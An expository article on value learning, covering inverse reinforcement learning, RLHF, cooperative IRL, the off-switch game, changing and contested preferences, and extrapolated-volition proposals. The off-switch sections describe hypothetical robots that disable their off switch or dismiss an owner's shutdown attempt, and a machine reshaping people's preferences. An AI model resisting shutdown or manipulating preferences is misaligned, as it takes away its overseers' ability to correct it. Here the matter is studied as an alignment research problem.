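# Value learning under changing and contested human preferences

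## How machines learn what people value, and what can change

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to get a system to infer what people want from data about them, such as their choices, ratings or words, and act on it. Specifying the goal by hand instead works for chess but works badly for most of what people ask of a machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Nobody knows quite how to score the robot's sensor readings so that a high score means a clean table, and a rough attempt often produces a robot that scores well without doing what its owner wanted.

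Learning the goal from people avoids this difficulty, but it usually involves assuming that the data reflect a single goal that stays the same over time and is shared by everyone who supplied them. People change their minds, populations turn over, and groups that had no say in a decision gain one. What a system should learn in these cases is disputed.

### Preferences, values and reward functions

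A preference ranks one option over another, such as a new clinic over a new road. A value is the more general concern behind the ranking, in this case perhaps health, or fairness to people without cars. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept, because a ranking gives no information about the reasons for it. Helpfulness, beauty and health are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. The difference between preferences and values becomes clear when circumstances change. Suppose two residents both rank the clinic first, one because she is ill and the other because he thinks the roads are good enough already. If five hard winters damage the roads, he may well want the new road while she still wants the clinic, even though neither has changed what they care about.

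Researchers use words like "values" and "preferences" loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 172 papers and finds values, goals and preferences used interchangeably to describe what a system should match. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) annotates 94 papers, most of which do not define values and use preferences as a substitute. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, explains that "value" in reinforcement learning means a numerical estimate of future reward, and that papers often use this sense alongside the moral one.

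A reward function assigns a number to each outcome. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize the total of those numbers. A designer usually supplies the function, but in value learning the system has to estimate it from evidence about what people want. The estimated function is closer to a preference than to a value, because it ranks outcomes without including the reasons for the ranking.

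### Learning from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that whoever is being observed is roughly pursuing that reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for the problem. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) illustrates it with a self-driving car merging onto a crowded motorway. To merge safely, the car needs some idea of what the driver already in the lane wants, such as how she trades speed against distance. The car can't observe this directly, but IRL can estimate it from recordings of drivers at such junctions.

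The procedure starts from a description of the situation as a Markov decision process. This is a list of possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Everything is filled in except the reward. The learner then takes the recordings, which are sequences of states and actions, supposes that the driver is doing the best she can under some reward function R, and searches for the R that best explains what she did. To keep the search manageable, researchers often restrict R to a weighted sum of features:

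R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and each φ measures a feature that might matter, such as speed or the gap to the next car. The weights w express how much each feature matters to the driver. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known application in which the learner recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, and engineers used the result to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

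Behaviour alone never determines R, because many reward functions fit any given set of recordings, including one that gives zero to everything and so makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell addressed this by choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner often doesn't need the true function. Its algorithm may never find the expert's weights, yet it performs close to the expert's level as measured by the expert's own, unknown reward. This is possible because total reward is a weighted sum of the features the behaviour produces, so a system that produces the same amount of each feature as the expert earns the same total, whatever the weights are.

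The notation builds in a fixed goal, because R depends on a state and an action but not on the date or on whose reward it is. The discount factor makes a reward in ten years count for less than the same reward today, but it does not allow the person to want something different by then. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also depends on a fixed goal. A system that reproduces what the expert did last year does well by last year's weights, but the guarantee no longer applies if the weights have changed. Arora and Doshi treat the case of several reward functions as an extension of the basic problem. Cooperative IRL, a variant in which a person and a robot act together to serve the person's reward function, also uses a single R.

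### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs only someone who can tell a better attempt from a worse one, whereas IRL needs someone who can perform the task. RLHF fits a reward model, an estimate of R, to people's comparisons of outputs, then trains the system to score well on that model.

In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, three processes run side by side:

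1. The system acts, in a video game or a simulated robot body, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise its predicted reward.
2. A person sees pairs of short clips of its behaviour, one to two seconds each, and marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model is refitted to all the comparisons collected so far, and the new predictions feed back into the first process.

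Contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement whose reward function is hard to write by hand.

Developers of language models apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps, as Lambert describes it. They first train a model to follow a user's instructions, then collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally use reinforcement learning to make the answers score higher. RLHF was central to the success of ChatGPT and is now one part of a larger training process, alongside imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. It mainly affects tone, style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and on which reasonable people can be expected to disagree.

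The step from comparisons to numbers relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person picks option i over option j:

P(i over j) = exp R(i) / (exp R(i) + exp R(j))

Suppose one answer has a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1. Then exp 2 is about 7.39, exp 1 is about 2.72, and the probability that people choose the first answer is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the gap between them. Training does the calculation in reverse, so if people chose the first answer 73 times in 100, the reward model fits best when the gap is about 1.

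*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the formula as a model of the person giving the labels, who has a utility function (a private scale of better and worse) and gives somewhat noisy reports based on it. IRL researchers commonly use a closely related model called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person is more likely to take an action the better it is for her, and an adjustable parameter sets how reliably she picks the best one. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

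The basic formula therefore treats all inconsistent answers as noise. A rater might pick the first answer 73% of the time in January, change her mind, and pick the second 73% of the time by June. If equal numbers of comparisons from the two months are pooled, each answer wins half the time. The best fit is then a gap of zero, which describes someone who does not care either way, even though she had a preference in both months. Two raters who disagreed steadily all year could produce the same result, because pooling comparisons amounts to an implicit vote among the raters.

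Christiano and colleagues recorded each comparison as two clips and a judgement, without noting who gave the judgement or when, and their training objective added up the error over all entries alike. They expected the reward model to change as comparisons came in, and chose learning algorithms that could cope with that, but they treated the preferences it was estimating as fixed. Lambert traces this habit to optimal control and early reinforcement learning, whose methods assumed stable rewards, and contrasts it with the observation that human preferences "constantly drift". A labeller's standards may shift within a single long session, even though training treats every judgement as independent of the last. It is difficult to tell from outside how much this matters in commercial systems. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data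 together with the methods they used to collect it.

For many purposes the assumption does little harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise it at length, accept that it is reasonable when a system deals with people briefly and apart from their wider social setting. A pilot's preferences among manoeuvres, for example, are unlikely to change in an afternoon. Problems arise when a system assists the same person for years or helps run something a whole community shares.

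### Three kinds of change

Individuals change their minds in several ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention learning new facts, finding out what one enjoys, reflecting on what one wants, and deliberately cultivating a taste, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better. They also mention adaptation, in which people come to want what their circumstances allow. It is fairly clear that a system should respect a preference that someone reached by learning more, but much less clear what it should do about a person who has stopped wanting something because she could never have it.

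A population's preferences can change without anyone in it changing their mind. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 60 would spend the next available money on roads and 40 on clinics. Then 20 of the people who favour roads die or move away, and 20 newcomers who favour clinics arrive. Now 60 people favour clinics and 40 favour roads. Surveys taken before and after would show a large swing in opinion, even though none of the residents who stayed throughout had changed their preference.

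People may also gain or lose voice, meaning a say in the decisions that set a system's objective or a place in the data used to set it. For example, a council might extend the vote, or a company that had collected ratings only in English might start collecting them in Hindi too. Voice can change in these ways even if everyone wants exactly what they wanted before. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives a good reason to treat changes in voice separately from changes in what people want. He separates the question of whether a system's objective captures the goals of its principals, the people on whose behalf it acts, from the question of who those principals are. A system can be accurate and transparent and still serve one group at the expense of another. In predictive policing, one of his examples, developers train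 systems on historical arrest records, and the communities that the police watch most closely have the least opportunity to correct the results.

LaCroix adds that such distinctions are cleaner in analysis than in practice, which is also true here. Newcomers arrive, get the vote some years later, and may want different things once they have it. Still, old data go wrong in different ways depending on what changed. When someone changes her mind, the record of her earlier choices is out of date. After a turnover of population, the record may still be accurate about people who are no longer there. McKinlay and colleagues warn that AI systems may reinforce outdated values. That warning applies to both cases, but it applies poorly to a change in who has a voice, because a record that left people out was incomplete from the start.

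### A city budget

A small example isolates the change in voice. A city divides 100 units of money each year between roads, which get x, and clinics, which get 100 − x. Only established residents vote, and year after year the record shows 90 for roads and 10 for clinics. A learner studies the record on the assumption that the city is maximising one fixed objective:

w ln(x) + (1 − w) ln(100 − x)

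This is the weighted sum from IRL with two features, and the weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the city cares about roads. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit spent on either service adds less than the one before. At the best budget, an extra unit would do equal good in either service, so w/x = (1 − w)/(100 − x), which simplifies to x = 100w. Since x is 90, the learner infers that w = 0.9. The fit is exact, and the learner predicts the next budget correctly as long as the electorate stays the same.

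Then the newer residents get the vote. The budget moves to 65 for roads and 35 for clinics, though the same people live in the city and want the same things as before. The learner still recommends 90/10, and by its objective the new budget is a mistake.

Adding the new budget to the old record does not help much. Ten years at 90 and one at 65 average about 88, which the city has never chosen. A learner fitted only to the latest year would infer w = 0.65 and recommend the right budget, but it would attribute the change to a loss of interest in roads rather than to the extension of the vote. It would then have no basis for predicting the effect of another change in the electorate.

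There are at least five views on what a system in this position should aim at instead. Some researchers would keep one stable objective and have the system stay uncertain about what it is, so that a surprising budget counts as evidence about an objective that hasn't changed. Others would aim at extrapolated preferences, meaning what people would want with more knowledge, reflection or experience. A third option is to update the objective as people's preferences change. A fourth approach models the budget as a bargain between groups, whose terms depend partly on what each side gets if they reach no agreement (the disagreement point). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for dropping preferences as the target and having the people affected agree on standards for the role that the system fills.

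## The case for one stable objective

Defenders of a single fixed objective accept that people's choices change, but deny that their underlying preferences have to change as well. A woman who carries an umbrella on Tuesday and leaves it at home on Wednesday has probably read a different forecast rather than changed her mind about getting wet. A man who stops taking a medicine after learning about its side effects still wants to be healthy. In a record of choices alone, both cases look like reversals, but new information explains them without any change in what the person wants.

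The strongest argument for this view is about method. A learner that can explain every surprise as a change in what people want will fit any record and predict very little. The learner refitted to the city's latest budget had this weakness. Looking for the circumstance that changed takes longer, but if the search succeeds, the learner can also predict what will happen when that circumstance changes again.

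### Taste as accumulated experience

Stigler and Becker (1977) made an extreme economists' version of this case in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They wrote that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and that arguing over them is as pointless as arguing over the Rocky Mountains. When behaviour changes, they argued, economists should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, however subtle.

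Stigler and Becker treat a household as a small producer. People combine a concert ticket with an evening of their time and what they already know about music to produce musical appreciation, and they enjoy that rather than the ticket itself. Past listening adds to a stock of experience, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital, and a larger stock makes each later hour of listening more productive. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had noticed that people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it, and he treated this as a change in the person. Stigler and Becker explain it by the growth of the stock, with the person's tastes held constant.

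Suppose a woman has 10 free hours a week and her utility is √M + √Z, where M is musical appreciation and Z is everything else she enjoys. An hour of listening produces S units of M, where S is her stock of experience, and an hour of anything else produces one unit of Z. She maximizes her utility by listening for 10S/(1 + S) hours. When she starts out, S is 1 and she listens for 5 hours. Some years later, S is 4 and she listens for 8. Her friends would say she has grown fonder of music, but her utility function has not changed. She listens more because each unit of appreciation now takes a quarter of the time it used to.

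The theory makes predictions that the explanation "her tastes changed" does not. For example, listening should grow more in youth, because a young listener has more years left to use the skill. Her hours need not rise at all if she wants little more appreciation even as her skill makes it easier to gain.

Stigler and Becker apply the same reasoning to heroin. Each dose reduces the user's capacity for later euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin over time, and a user who badly wants it takes more heroin but feels less euphoria. Stigler and Becker add that a user who accurately foresaw these effects would be worse off if someone prevented him from using. Few people would want a machine to infer from a rising dose that stopping the user would make him worse off.

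They concede that the thesis cannot be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. A critic writing in Mises Daily objects that they rule out changes of taste only by definition. This objection matters more for a machine than for an economist, because a machine that records only the woman's hours never observes the stock S. A rise from 5 hours to 8 is consistent with S going from 1 to 4, but it is equally consistent with S staying at 1 and the weight she puts on music doubling. Value learning at least doesn't need the boldest part of the thesis, that tastes are much the same in everyone. It needs only each person, or each community, to have a stable objective.

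### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) built that assumption into a design for machines. It addresses two faults in ordinary IRL. First, a robot that infers a person's reward function from watching her get coffee every morning, and adopts it as its own, would end up trying to get coffee for itself. It should instead have the permanent objective of maximising her reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, IRL assumes that the person acts as though the robot were not there, but making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach. The robot would learn more if she explained the steps and showed it where she keeps the spare beans, and if it asked her what the buttons do.

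Cooperative IRL therefore describes a game for two players, which goes as follows:

1. Chance fixes the starting state of the world and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. She sees θ. The robot doesn't, though both players know how likely each value was.
2. At every step both players see the state of the world and choose an action, and each sees what the other did.
3. Both score the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action, the robot's action and θ. The world then moves to a new state.

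Because their scores are identical, the person gains by teaching and the robot by learning, without either being told to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play as well as possible using only the state of the world and its current probabilities for the different values of θ, without storing everything that has happened.

In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple, where θ is between 0 and 1, and the robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. If she makes two staples, θ must be below 1/3, so the robot's estimate of θ becomes 1/6, the average over that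 range. By that estimate, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

The same example shows why a sensible person will sometimes do the task badly on purpose. Let θ be 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is worth 1.02 to her now, and making one of each is worth only 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, whereas one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. In general, making one of each is worth 51 over the whole game and making staples is worth 92(1 − θ), so one of each is better than staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. An IRL system that assumed she was only maximising her immediate reward would misjudge her preferences.

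Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, using a program in place of the person. On every measure they used, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a more accurate estimate of the reward than expert demonstrations did.

θ is drawn at random at the start and then stays fixed. The definition calls it a "static" parameter to distinguish it from the state of the world, which changes from step to step. The robot can therefore learn from a surprising action what the person wanted all along, but it cannot represent a change in what she wants.

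### Why an uncertain machine asks first

The approach is attractive in practice because it gives a machine a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. A robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either let it continue or switch it off.

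Suppose a household robot could throw out some boxes in the attic. It estimates a 60% chance that this is worth +10 to the owner, and a 40% chance that it is worth −10 because the boxes contain letters she would hate to lose. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, an owner who knows what she wants will let it proceed in the good case and switch it off in the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Letting her decide therefore gains 4 over acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational owner this gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both cases.

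The gain depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain the clearance is worth 2 gains nothing by consulting an owner who never makes mistakes. If she presses the wrong button one time in ten, waiting is worth only 1.8, so the robot does better to act. The uncertain robot still gets 5 by waiting for the same owner, and would stop consulting her only if she were wrong more than 40% of the time.

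A robot should not defer to people in every case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't make the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be useless to them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance. A robot that is too sure of itself, and knows that people make mistakes, has less reason to let them switch it off, while one that is too unsure asks so often that it gets little done.

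The result has limits, which the original paper acknowledges. The game lasts for one decision, and the robot can learn what its owner wants only from her use of the off switch. If it could learn this some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself.

### What Russell says about change

Stuart Russell co-authored both 2016 papers. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) set out the approach for general readers as three principles, which he repeats in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: (1) the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences; (2) the machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are; and (3) the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

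Russell can hold all of this and still accept that preferences change. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a reader's review of the book, lists among its main points that preferences depend on context and change over time, and that systems should consult people rather than carry out preset goals. In the essay, Russell describes the "plasticity" of preferences as an open problem of great importance. Philosophers have to work out how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences will change, and engineers have to make sure that a machine gains nothing by changing people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

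Russell holds fixed only the instruction to serve human preferences, whatever they are. This is a weaker and more plausible assumption than the constant θ of cooperative IRL. But the instruction is incomplete if a person has different preferences in January and June.

### Writing the person into the objective

Defenders can reply that the mathematics already allows for changes in what a person wants, because the reward can depend on the person's condition as well as on the world. Someone who is hungry wants breakfast, and an hour after eating she doesn't want a second one. A single fixed rule covers both facts if hunger is one of its inputs. Stigler and Becker's stock of musical experience works in the same way.

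The reply seems right for hunger and new information, and even critics largely accept it in these cases. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment methods wrongly assume static preferences, but they agree that it would be strange to say that someone who has merely eaten or learned a fact has a new reward function.

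They also show that the reply extends to every other case. Any standard that scores a whole history of what happened and what the person was like at each point can be turned into an ordinary problem with one fixed reward function. The state records the complete history, and the only reward comes at the last step and equals the score that the standard assigns. The best policies in this problem are exactly the best policies by the chosen standard. Because a fixed objective is always available, however much the person changes, its availability is no evidence that she has stayed the same.

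The difficulty lies in choosing the standard. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she changes her mind between January and June, and that the two Alices rate a dinner in June like this:

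| Who judges the June dinner | Fast food | Healthy meal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice in June | 4 | 1 | Fast food |
| Alice in January | −3 | 2 | Healthy meal |
| The average of the two | 0.5 | 1.5 | Healthy meal |

Each row gives a fixed function of the meal and of Alice's condition. All three are mathematically consistent, and they disagree about dinner.

Carroll and colleagues interpret the reply in two ways. The first is that the person should judge each moment as she is then, which is the first row. They call this choice arbitrary, because people also have preferences about times when they will be different. Most of us would object now to a future in which someone manipulates us and we are happy about it. On the second interpretation, the enlarged reward function does not specify who the judge is, so it does not answer the question. The judge could be an idealised Alice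 who knows more and has thought for longer, but that is a different view with its own difficulties.

The city could try the same approach by adding the electorate to the state. One fixed rule would then recommend 90/10 under the old electorate and 65/35 under the new one, matching the whole record. Many people would approve of that rule, but whoever writes it has already decided that each electorate should judge its own budget, and budget data could not have settled that question.

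### One record, several goals

Even with a lot of data, a learner may be unable to identify a person's stable objective, because it observes only her behaviour, which depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it.

Take a woman who walks home past a bakery every evening and buys a doughnut every time. At least four accounts fit her behaviour perfectly, and they call for different kinds of help:

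| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnuts | She picks the best option | Fetch her a doughnut |
| To avoid doughnuts | She gives in when she smells them | Suggest another way home |
| Neither in particular | She follows a habit | Leave her alone |
| To avoid doughnuts | She always picks the worst option | Do the opposite of what she does |

A thousand more evenings of the same kind would not favour any of these accounts over the others. The last account is absurd, but the walks home do not rule it out. A general preference for simple explanations does little to exclude it either, because it is not much more complicated than the first account. It only swaps "best" for "worst" and reverses the goal. Carroll and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann, among others, as having shown that it is impossible in general to learn people's biases from their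 behaviour. Learning them requires something from outside the record of behaviour, such as an assumption about how people make mistakes.

Inferring preferences from someone who makes mistakes is harder than the problem Ng and Russell faced in 2000, which was to choose among reward functions for a person known to act well. When the learner must also estimate the person's mistakes, each reward function can be made to fit the person's behavior by pairing it with some pattern of error. Methods that ignore mistakes can instead mistake them for preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that such methods can infer that people prefer the clickbait they click on, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

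The same ambiguity affects whether the objective is stable. The rater who favoured one answer in January and the other in June may have come to want something different, or she may have wanted the same thing throughout and learned in March that the first answer contained an error. Her choices fit both accounts, so a designer has to assume either stability or change. Critics therefore cannot refute the stable view merely by showing that choices shift.

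### What a wrong model does with more data

More data ordinarily improves an estimate. But if none of the explanations a learner considers is true, more data usually makes it settle on the one that fits the data best and grow more certain, as though that explanation were true.

Suppose the rater did change her mind, so that pooling her January and June comparisons gives an estimated gap of zero. The standard error of this estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, is about 2/√n for n comparisons, so it falls from 0.2 after 100 comparisons to 0.02 after 10,000. Collecting more comparisons therefore reduces the uncertainty around an estimate that was wrong in both months.

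In the city budget example, a learner that assumes a fixed objective adjusts slowly when budgets change. If its best estimate is the average of all past budgets, then after ten years at 90 it would need forty years of budgets at 65 before its recommendation for roads fell to 70.

Misplaced certainty also undermines the argument for deference. In the off-switch game, the robot's reason to wait shrinks to nothing as its uncertainty does. If the owner of the attic spent ten years telling the robot to throw old papers away but has since become attached to the letters, she has a good reason to stop it. But a robot that assumes her objective never changed has ten years of evidence that she wants the letters thrown away, and may treat her attempt to switch it off as a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

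Defenders have some good answers. One is that the robot in this story is overconfident, a mistake their own theory warns against. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell designers to represent the machine's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine is hard to correct. An accurate account would include the chance that the model of the person is wrong. This helps, but a machine that never becomes sure of anything keeps interrupting people with questions it should be able to answer.

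It also helps to assume that people are imperfect. In their navigation experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the demonstrator to be, and the robot did best with an intermediate setting. When it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstrations, and when it assumed perfect behaviour, it couldn't tell many different rewards apart. A more ambitious plan is to learn people's biases and rewards together, though Carroll and colleagues consider this difficult even under the favourable assumptions its proponents have tried.

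The best answer is probably that cooperative IRL was never meant to work from a record of behaviour alone. The robot can ask the woman whether she would like to walk home another way, and she has every reason to tell it. Her reply is also behaviour that needs interpreting, so asking doesn't remove the ambiguity in principle, but in practice people settle the doughnut question this way all the time. Asking helps less when the robot's model cannot represent the answer, and a model where θ is constant cannot represent "I used to want that".

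Some recent work reduces how much of the objective has to be stable. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) criticise cooperative IRL for learning what people want without an explicit account of the values involved. Their method learns separately what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each person gives it, so people can share an understanding of safety and still disagree about how much it matters. They tested it on two simulated problems, firefighting and choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. A defender of stability could use this separation to claim only that the meanings are constant, and allow the weights to change. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep each person's weights constant, so someone who reconsidered her priorities halfway through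 the recordings would get a single set of weights that is a compromise between the two periods.

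## The case for aiming at what people would come to value

A machine that learned exactly what American voters wanted in 1800 would have learned to tolerate slavery. More data would not have corrected it, because many voters sincerely approved of slavery. People who favour extrapolated preferences think we are probably in a similar position, and that later generations will see some of what we want today as a serious mistake, though we can't yet tell which part. They conclude that a system should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, even if nobody wants it yet.

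### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version of this view is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky imagines a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky says that his "volition" is box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky wanted a future AI system, far more capable than any person, to work out the volition of all humanity on much harder questions. It would model individual minds in detail and estimate what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become less hateful. If he were less hateful,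 he would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition. The system would also estimate how people would change one another's minds if they "had grown up farther together", since nobody forms their values alone.

Some extrapolations are safer than others. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. She would readily agree that she wants the box with the diamond, but she might find the wishes of a vastly more intelligent version of herself incomprehensible. He also wanted the system to track how unpredictable and self-contradictory each extrapolation is.

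People's extrapolated wishes may still conflict. Yudkowsky expected many conflicts to disappear because they rest on factual mistakes or on impulses that people would disown. He did not want a simple majority vote to decide the rest, since a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. He also wanted the system to require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but it may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it. If people's wishes turn out not to cohere at all, which is possible, the system should stop safely.

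This gives minorities no guarantee. Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of people might agree, even after reflection, to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the outcome and approve or reject it, but not edit it. While writing the essay, he removed the weighting rules from the starting design, because a system that has to compromise on everything may never replace a bad rule for compromising. The design was meant only to find out what arrangement people would want next. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, and lists the possibility that human values don't converge among its main problems.

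Yudkowsky's argument against freezing present values has lasted better. A short list of moral principles would leave out most of what people care about, so a machine that followed it might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. The people who wrote the list would also have no special claim to be right. Yudkowsky asks what advice we would give to terrorists who were building such a machine and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. They would ignore us if we told them to adopt our values, but they might listen if we told them to distrust their present opinions and take everyone's considered wishes into account. He thinks we should follow the same advice.

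He also warns against letting earlier generations veto later values. Even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and he expects that something about a good future would horrify us too. This makes the Last Judge's job very difficult, because a horrifying outcome could be either moral progress or a malfunction.

### Learning from nine centuries of text

Yudkowsky did not say how to build the system he proposed. Twenty years later, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried to learn the direction of moral change from history. Yudkowsky had rejected that reading of his proposal when a reader asked whether the system would extend historical trends. He answered that it would model individual minds.

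Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022, mostly in English, and trained two language models on the text of each century, from the 13th to the 21st. The models stood in for the people of their time. A questionnaire of 5,104 items turned each model's answers into 19 numbers, covering matters such as honesty, loyalty and beliefs about the universe. An AI system then moved through the centuries in order, learning from the answers it met, and faced three tasks:

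- **Follow:** match the values of the current century.
- **Predict:** come close to the values of the whole series, with later centuries counting for more.
- **Coevolve:** influence the simulated people, who also learn from the system, so that their values end up close to those of later centuries.

The simplest algorithm, "lifelong", retrained the system on each century's answers, so it adapted only after preferences had changed. The "extrapolative" algorithms fitted a curve to recent answers and trained the system on the curve's predictions. Suppose we record a preference for one answer over another as +1 and the opposite preference as −1, and the record over three centuries is −1, −1, +1. The lifelong algorithm trains on +1. A straight line through the last two points predicts +3 for the next century, which the extrapolative algorithm treats as three copies of the same comparison. A quadratic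 curve through all three points predicts +11 for the century after that, which the algorithm limits to five copies.

If people had changed their minds one century earlier, the record would be −1, +1, +1, and the quadratic curve would predict −5 under Qiu and colleagues' formula. If +1 meant that slavery is wrong, the algorithm would train the system to approve of slavery again, because people had rejected it and then kept rejecting it.

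The best scores for each kind of algorithm were close:

| Task | Perfect score | Best lifelong score | Best extrapolative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Predict | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| Coevolve | 45 | 38.65 | 38.96 |

Trying to predict the future therefore brought no clear advantage, even on the task that rewarded it. Some combinations failed badly, and a few left the model unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues called the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". They also found that their century models reflected historical values only weakly. On some basic moral questions, models from every century gave similar answers, which makes a high score easier to get.

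A deeper problem is that much moral change depends on new ideas, and extrapolating trends in people's answers to existing questions cannot produce new questions. Qiu and colleagues accept this and suggest that AI systems might instead help with moral philosophy.

### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) relied on people's judgements about moral learning rather than on predictions. They objected to averaging people's values because people learn what matters as they go through life, and an average discards what the most experienced have learned.

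They define a value by what a person pays attention to in a choice, excluding anything that is only a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and quiet enough for a close conversation, but only the closeness counts as a value. In a given context, one value is "wiser" than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against other concerns.

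The process had four steps:

1. Each participant picked a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to, and wrote the answer up as a "values card".
2. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether these people had become wiser.
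3. If most of them agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They called the resulting network a moral graph.
4. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages that gives more weight to an arrow from a highly ranked value.

PageRank can produce a different winner than counting arrows. Suppose three values each have an arrow to value A, and A has one arrow to value D. A receives more arrows, but at PageRank's usual setting D scores about 13% higher because most of A's score passes to D. This helps if people who agree that A is wise would also trust A's supporters to recognise something wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption needs more research.

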